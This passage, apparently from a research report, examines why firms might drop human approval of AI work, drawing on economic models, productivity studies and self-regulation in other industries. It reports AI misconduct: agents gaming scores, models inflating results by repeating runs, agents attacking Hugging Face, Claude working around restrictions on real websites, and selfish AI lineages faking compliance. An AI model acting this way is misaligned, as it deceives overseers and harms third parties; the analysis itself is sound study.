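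They conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would be self-enforcing. That follows from dominance if the game is played once, but not if the firms meet again and can see what the others have done. In the example, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 0.045 per task in each round until the others respond, and then loses 0.045 per task in each round compared with continued restraint. A grim trigger would therefore sustain the agreement if δ were at least 0.5 and cheating were detected after one round. The threshold is 0.5 for any number of firms, as long as they automate some but not all of their tasks.

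Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas anticipate this objection, replying that automation is hard to reverse, that rivals cannot observe it, and that defection is harder to detect among many firms. Irreversibility seems the weaker point, since the other firms can punish a defector just by automating too. Secrecy is a more serious problem, but rivals can see some automation. In February 2026, for example, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive publicly gave AI as the reason.

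The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, not loss of control. The AI does exactly what its owners want, and a firm could automate most of its tasks while still requiring a person to approve every important decision. So the model supports the idea that competition can push firms to delegate more than is good for them, but it can't be used to judge how dangerous that delegation is. The result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, because each firm's automation then creates customers for its rivals and firms automate too little. A monopolist automates the amount that maximizes its own profits, since it bears the whole loss of demand.

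### When losses from misbehaving AI restrain a firm

If AI agents sometimes misbehave, their owners may have a selfish reason to limit them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models many small firms that each give an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as raising its score on a test without doing the job the test is meant to measure. Pinter borrows Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse what the agent has already done.

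The agent values its firm's profit as well as its score. Diverting capacity raises the probability *q* of a loss that hits the whole economy and leaves every firm with a fraction *ρ* of its income. A firm therefore expects to keep a fraction *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq* of its profit. The agent diverts an amount *b* at which

*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful AI work) = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

The right-hand side, where *ψ* and *b*₀ are constants, is the amount one more unit of diversion adds to the score, and it shrinks as *b* grows. If *ψ* = 10, *b*₀ = 1, *m* = 1 and a unit of useful work brings in 2, the agent diverts 4 units.

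Prices can limit how much capacity agents withdraw from useful work. When agents across the economy do less of this work, firms want fewer employees to work alongside them, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit returns some capacity to useful work.

The shared danger, by contrast, increases diversion. If the risk of a common loss lowers *m* to 0.8, the agent in the example diverts 5.25 units instead of 4, before any change in wages, because the loss would hurt profits but not its score. This feedback can produce two equilibria. In one, agents divert little and the economy does well. In the other, they divert a lot, and the resulting likelihood of a loss makes useful work even less attractive.

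An owner deciding how much AI to install will count the capacity that its own agent is going to waste, but not the extra risk that the agent creates for everyone else. In Pinter's one-sector economy, firms can therefore install too much AI, and people would be better off if all firms cut back slightly together. This result can change when there are two sectors. For example, more AI in device production can raise the price of software enough to draw software agents back to useful work, so that total diversion falls.

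Checking the agents more closely may not solve the problem either. If every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better, because it can reduce diversion without reducing useful production.

This market discipline depends on the agent caring about profit. If it cared only about its score, it would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the models were estimating the behaviour of AI agents like themselves.

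### Losing control without deciding to

In the models described so far, somebody chooses how much to delegate or how hard to race. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) replaces this choice with natural selection among AI lineages. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share the same underlying model and infrastructure, and it spreads when people deploy more copies. Some copies use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything for their own replication. Selection determines which behaviour becomes common, and neither the AI systems nor the people need to plan it.

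Helping people slows a lineage down, so it has to bring some advantage. In the model, the advantage comes when shared infrastructure fails and takes down many copies at once, because people can then restore the lineages that helped them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A selfish lineage doubles in a normal year and shrinks to 10% of its size in a year with a failure. A helpful lineage grows by only 50% in a normal year, but it keeps 60% of its size in a year with a failure because people restore it. Over five years with one failure, the selfish lineage grows 1.6-fold (2⁴ × 0.1) and the helpful one grows about threefold (1.5⁴ × 0.6). If the selfish lineage can repair enough of the damage itself to keep 40% of its size, it grows 6.4-fold and takes over.

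Lo and Zhao find two thresholds of this kind. If people are too poor at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, selection favors no helpfulness. The same happens if AI systems can restore themselves well enough, even when people judge them perfectly.

AI systems may cross the second threshold gradually, as they get better at self-repair. They can also outgrow their dependence on people without any technical improvement. If the number of AI systems keeps growing and people can restore only a limited number, each system gets less help and has less reason to earn it.

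People may also stop judging carefully. Checking an AI system's behavior before renewing it takes time and money, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, including people who never check. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, and in the model the careful people can die out.

Human survival can require more helpfulness than selection favors, so some alignment may persist without being enough for humans to survive. In the model, however, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens them too.

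Unlike bacteria, a company's board can decide to stop using a product even if the product is spreading. Lo and Zhao allow for this by adding human control over which systems people deploy. In their model, this control works if the penalties for selfish behaviour are strong, but not so strong that evading them or faking compliance pays better than obeying. When the controls end, the good behaviour erodes unless people keep rewarding it. A voluntary limit that a company drops after a few years without incident might therefore have little lasting effect.

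### Is acceleration dominant for every actor?

If acceleration were the dominant strategy for every actor, voluntary restraint would fail in a single round. Dasdan (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. The paper's five conditions describe a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which enforcement is difficult. On a scoring system that Dasdan calls heuristic, governing transformative AI ranks as a worse case than climate change or nuclear weapons.

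Dasdan makes a conditional claim about AI, that its development has this structure if its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Proof-checking software has verified the theorems, but this doesn't establish what any firm or state would gain by accelerating. The paper also leaves open whether repeated play could sustain restraint in AI.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled states weighing the advantage of reaching AGI first against the risks. The model suggests that their incentives will keep favouring acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. That argument works if opponents can see the country's choice and respond, which fairly describes a contest that lasts years. It doesn't work in a game where both sides choose once and at the same time.

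The most direct test is Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.

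In the simplest version, the risk is a constant *λ* per year whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a rival will race regardless, racing instead of keeping pace raises a firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing these two numbers with *λ* gives three cases. For illustration, let *α* be 40% a year, *β* 20% a year and *g* one half.

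- If *λ* is below 10% a year, the firms cannot keep pacing forever.
- If *λ* is between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

So acceleration is not dominant for every actor. Below 10%, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, which is what Oye called deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The middle case resembles a stag hunt.

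This result offers limited reassurance. A 10% yearly risk of disaster is very high, and the cutoffs rise in proportion to *α* and *β*, so a more profitable market makes racing harder to stop. Firms that start too far ahead of safety will keep racing even under the strategy that otherwise leads to pacing, because they would forgo too much profit while waiting for safety to catch up. The model also has only two firms, and pausing costs each of them only the profits it forgoes.

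### Prizes, outsiders and secrets

The races that firms run at a loss depend heavily on how much more the winner gets than everyone else. If runners-up also earned a good return, a firm would have less reason to join a race that it wished nobody would run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three influences on racing: the contest for the prize, how heavily firms discount the future, and the danger that each firm imposes on the rest. Sharing the prize more evenly would directly reduce only the first. It would not reduce excessive automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model or diversion in Pinter's, where there is no prize.

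Those two results depend instead on harm that falls on others. A single owner of all the firms would count the lost customers, and an investor in Pinter's model ignores the risk to other firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster destroys the racing firms' own profits, so they sometimes hold back without outside pressure. Harm to the public, however large, would not slow them unless they cared about the public or had to pay for the damage.

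Hidden actions make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay and discounts future profits at 25% a year. With the growth rates above and a risk of 15% a year, pacing can survive a delay of about four years. If the risk is 11%, pacing can survive a delay of only about eight months, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds and then keep it. If the risk is above 20%, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access) report on their internal progress.

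Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information, finding that the teams in their model were safest when they knew nothing. Timing explains most of the difference. These teams choose a safety level only once, so if they learn that a rival is close, they can only be tempted to lower it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can also use that information to respond to a rival that breaks away, and the prospect of a response discourages rivals from trying. Openness should therefore help most while there is still time to respond, and could do harm near the end of a race that one firm expects to win outright. An evaluator might reduce that harm by reporting whether a firm has kept to its limit without revealing how close it is to winning.

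## How much does an actor gain by delegating more?

In the Alder and Birch game, *a* is what a firm gains by dropping human approval while its rival keeps it. Birch may gain much more than *a* from AI as a whole, because its agents can write code and compare suppliers while a person still approves the results. But only the extra gain from removing that person gives Birch a reason to break the limit. Most research on AI and productivity measures the total gain, so estimating *a* takes some indirect reasoning.

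### The arithmetic of dropping review

Suppose a change to Birch's website used to take four days to write and test, and one day for a colleague to review. If AI speeds up writing and testing by a factor of *s*, a change takes 1 + 4/*s* days with review and 4/*s* days without it. Dropping review therefore speeds up each change by a further factor of 1 + *s*/4.

| Speed-up of the other work (*s*) | Days with review | Days without review | Gain from dropping review |
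|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 5 | 4 | 1.25 times faster |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 times faster |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 times faster |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 times faster |
| 50 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 13.5 times faster |

While Birch keeps the review, AI can only cut the cycle to one day, which is five times faster than before. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. So each better model helps a firm that keeps its limit on AI authority less than the last one did, and makes dropping the limit more tempting.

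If review took a share *r* of the original cycle, the gain from dropping it is 1 + *rs*/(1 − *r*). For a light review that took 5% of the cycle, with *s* = 10, the gain is only about 1.5 times. A firm that wants its limit to last could therefore reserve human approval for the few decisions that matter most.

The table overstates the gain from dropping review if AI can't speed up some other step either. Suppose one of the four working days is spent waiting for a supplier. At *s* = 10, the cycle then takes 2.3 days with review and 1.3 without, so dropping review makes it 1.8 times as fast, rather than 3.5 times. However much AI improves, this speedup can't exceed 2.

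Birch's programmers can also start on the next change while they wait for approval. In that case, Birch's output is limited by how many changes its reviewers can handle, and it could hire more reviewers. Dropping review would then mainly save wages. It would save nothing if repairing the mistakes that reviewers used to catch took more than a day per change, although AI may speed up repairs too.

### A company that doubled its output

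*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

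The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI tools with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They estimated that taking up the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at the same time, and better AI may or may not have caused it.

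The changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company did not limit spending on AI tools, and it had a lot of new code, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Human review fell behind. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

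| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. He and colleagues don't estimate how much output it gained by reviewing less, but their figures allow a rough guess. If the reviewers were already doing as much as they could, and the company had still required human review for 89% of changes, it could have shipped only about three quarters as many changes as it did. Reviewing less would then have let it ship 1.3 times as much. If it had instead required written comments for 39% of changes, the figure would be almost 1.9. Both numbers are probably too high, because the company could have asked more people to review.

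The company seems to have suffered little harm from this so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A manager at Birch who saw the same figures might reasonably conclude that human review had been a waste of time, and might not find out otherwise for years.

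### From code to finished products

A firm gains little from writing code faster if the code never reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI's gains shrink between writing software and releasing it. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, coding activity rose by up to 180% among developers who used AI tools, but they started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than developers who didn't.

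Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. Under a standard economic formula that uses this elasticity and gives both kinds of effort equal starting weight, a 180% increase in AI effort raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more.

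This could make dropping approval look very attractive, since approval is one of the human steps slowing everything down. But a firm that stops approving code still needs people to decide what to build, talk to customers and fix problems that nobody foresaw. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. If Birch's customers ignore most of its new features, Birch gains little by releasing them sooner.

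### The speed-up in AI research

AI research may be different, because a developer can use its own improvements without waiting for customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and internal systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

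Kwa, a researcher at the independent AI evaluation group METR, applied similar bottleneck arithmetic to the eightfold figure. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise suggests that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the extra code would not have been worth writing before.

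Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website. This result supports using it alongside human reviewers but is weak evidence for replacing them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the pace of research directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate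 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's figures to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

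Researchers themselves may have sped up far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which is four to nine times.
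3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the speed-up in labour may have to be about ten times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers the final number very uncertain. It does roughly match informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The same steps also limit what a developer could gain by dropping approvals. Suppose this makes research labour 3.5 times faster, as in the table at *s* = 10. If labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve only √3.5, or about 1.9, times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less than that, because removing approvals adds no computing power. The developer would still gain a big advantage over a rival.

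These estimates for Anthropic don't measure the temptation to break a limit, because people there were still directing and reviewing the work. The *Technical primer*, an introduction to automated AI research from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in November 2026 AI agents were writing code, running experiments and, in some projects, proposing their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

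### When removing people makes the work worse

Dropping human judgement speeds up research only if the AI's judgement is good enough. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of them, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A developer that let the model choose every step would gain where its researchers would have gone wrong and lose where they would have chosen well, and it often would not know which case it was in.

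In another of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

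The results were much worse when the agents had to invent something useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of computing time each to find a new training method as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time it took. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

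Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote that some repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully, which reduces its value. A developer that skipped the checking would finish sooner but build on false results.

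Owen and Bye also stress how fast AI is improving. Newer models did better on the task, although these models probably knew the human method from their training. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers does not show that AI can automate research as a whole. On such narrow tasks, an automatic test can often replace human approval at little risk, so a developer has the most to gain by delegating them. In open-ended research, review takes longer, so dropping it would save more time but would also be more likely to let bad work through.

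### Could the gain be decisive?

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have a major incentive to take people out of the loop because the first to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody has measured an advantage of that size. A developer that moves 1.7 times as fast as a rival gains 0.7 months of progress each month, measured at the rival's pace, so after six months it would be 4.2 months ahead. If the rival then adopted the same methods, it would take about two and a half months to reach the point where the leader was when it switched. The rival could still retaliate, so the gain would not be decisive. A lead from dropping human approvals alone would usually be smaller, since a rival that kept them could still use AI for everything else.

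If progress compounds, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a small head start can become a large advantage. If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader three months later, the delay stays the same but the gap in capability keeps growing, perhaps until the rival can no longer retaliate.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed up labour more and more just to keep progress at the new pace.

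Rivals may also catch up quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI uses its own models throughout the development cycle, so Anthropic is not alone in automating its research. Methods can leak too. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it expects that rivals could use that information. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. A thief would still need enough computing power to use either.

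A developer might break a limit without proof that it would win outright. In the earlier example, cheating was worthwhile once the chance of winning in a round rose above about 32%. Managers who believe the forecasts for 2027 could estimate their own chances to be that high, and might worry even more that a rival's managers have done the same. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly from a pause in AI development as enormous, because whoever continues could take the lead.

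### Who pays when delegation goes wrong?

Whether mistakes deter a firm from delegating depends on who pays for them. Suppose each change to Birch's website earns $10,000. A reviewer catches every serious mistake, but an unreviewed change has a 1% chance of a mistake that costs Birch $100,000 and its customers $1 million. If *s* = 10, Birch can make 3.5 unreviewed changes in the time one reviewed change takes. Birch gains 3.5 × ($10,000 − $1,000), or $31,500, from the unreviewed changes and only $10,000 from the reviewed one, so it drops the review. If Birch had to pay for its customers' losses too, the unreviewed changes would be worth 3.5 × ($10,000 − $11,000), or −$3,500, and it would keep the review.

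In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Hugging Face was the direct victim, though it presumably had no say in how much OpenAI's agents could do on their own. The bad publicity and pauses that followed also hurt AI developers, but they depended on people finding out about the attack.

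In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The same month, Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

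The website operators had to deal with what Claude did, while the largest known setback for Anthropic was its own decision to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably made some of them slower or less realistic. It is unclear whether human approval would have prevented these actions. A person who read each request carefully might have stopped a false police tip, but most testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

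Courts can make a developer pay for harm to other people. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the case is so recent that it has probably cost the company little compared with what faster progress could earn. The prospect of paying in full could persuade developers to keep their approvals, as it does Birch, but the threat is weaker if judgment comes years later, and weaker still for a developer that expects a decisive gain before then.

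## Have other industries kept limits that one member could profit by breaking?

A developer that keeps human approvals while its rivals drop them accepts a disadvantage for a benefit that everyone shares. Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, geneticists and stock traders have faced a similar choice. Only the traders were deciding how much to leave to machines, but in each field a member could gain by ignoring a limit that the others kept.

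### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms hurt the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

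The pollution code required firms to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed itself once a year. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A firm that skipped the work saved money and could still advertise its membership.

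King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They could do so because American law had required larger plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They compared the firms in three steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by how toxic each one was. A pound of the most toxic chemicals counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.
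2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release. A plant's score was how far above or below that figure it came.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants, then compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size and how dirty a firm was to begin with.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The gap was 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the usual variation in a firm's score (a standard deviation of about 0.4). Once the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

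This is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. Dirty firms had the most to gain from membership, which made them look like everyone else, and they could neglect the codes after joining because outsiders could not see what they did. The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a trade association can help its members by improving their public image. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms rose after a major crisis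 and fell once the programme existed. So Responsible Care may have given its members the shared benefit they wanted most without making them cleaner.

Later research found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. With a different statistical method, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

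The difference could come from who bears the damage. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A firm that already wants to avoid explosions needs no penalty to follow a code that explains how. Restraint may have been close to the dominant strategy for accidents, whereas for pollution the firms were nearer to a prisoner's dilemma.

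From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, but a company with such a system can still pollute.

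The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, that figure doesn't show what the programme contributed. Emissions across the industry nearly halved during the years King and Lenox studied, so members could have claimed a large improvement then too.

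### Nuclear power: peers, an insurer and a regulator

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear operator. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and enforce standards stricter than the law required. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of INPO's early years and judges it a surprising success. The operators were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

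An operator could still save money by putting off repairs or running a plant it should have shut down. INPO looks for this by sending in other operators' staff. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, reported that about 20 people spent two weeks at a site for each inspection, with several more weeks of preparation and review. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. INPO inspected each site every two years.

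INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Embarrassment was the mildest penalty. The operators insure their plants through a mutual company they own, and it sees INPO's grades and charges well-run plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, or it would probably lose its cover. No company had ever left. The insurer had reason to care about the grades because it would have to pay for damage to a badly run plant.

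Operators face pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, as well as from the insurer. INPO normally keeps its findings from the public, but it tells the NRC about serious problems. Starting in 1984, INPO inspectors repeatedly found safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This gave other operators good reason to take a bad INPO grade seriously.

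According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years. The industry's senior executives reviewed the institute and gave it more authority rather than letting it weaken.

By 2011 the industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and its rate of collective radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of what it had been. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, since the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years and there was no group of operators outside INPO to compare against. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years and had missed the damage.

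King and Lenox point to three advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care: fewer companies, a regulator that could punish them, and weaker economic competition. Weaker competition may matter most for AI. Many American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, and state officials set their prices. A utility that spent an extra month on repairs lost income, but it did not lose customers to a neighboring utility. In terms of the Alder and Birch game, the utility's cost *b* of restraining while a rival did not was close to zero.

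The NRC's vote on 25 March 2026 for a lighter system of oversight will test this arrangement. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the new system and related measures cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, partly because the plants have performed so well. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN report on the plans, writes that the cuts make more self-policing possible. The NRC has told its staff to assess the changes by December 2028 and then review the agency's agreement with INPO. INPO's standards could slip as inspections decrease if INPO worked mainly because operators feared the regulator, but they should hold if the insurer and the annual meeting were enough.

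### Gene research: a short pause and a lone defector

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or DNA from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few remained off limits.

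No scientist is known to have broken the pause, although one who did might have been first to an important discovery. The pause was easy to keep partly because it lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and most of their leaders knew one another. Scientists also gained nothing from a discovery until they published it, and publishing would have revealed the breach to the people who had agreed to wait.

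Competition soon put more strain on the rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made its own version of them a condition of its grants. Early the next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene, and it used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public did not learn what had happened until the journal *Science* reported it that autumn. The researchers' main penalty was having to explain themselves to a Senate committee.

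The experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and NIH began loosening its guidelines within a few years, so scientists never had to keep the strictest rules for decades. Asilomar therefore shows that researchers can stop for a while when they are unsure of a danger. It is weaker evidence about whether they would hold back for long from something they knew to be profitable.

The norm against editing human embryos for birth did not hold. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called such editing irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines already prohibited it but set no clear punishment. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A few American scientists had known of his plans,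 and some had argued against them, but none had warned the public.

He seems to have hoped for fame, and perhaps for business. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later changed its criminal law to cover implanting edited embryos. The punishment may deter others, but it could not undo the changes to the children's genes, which they may pass on to their own children.

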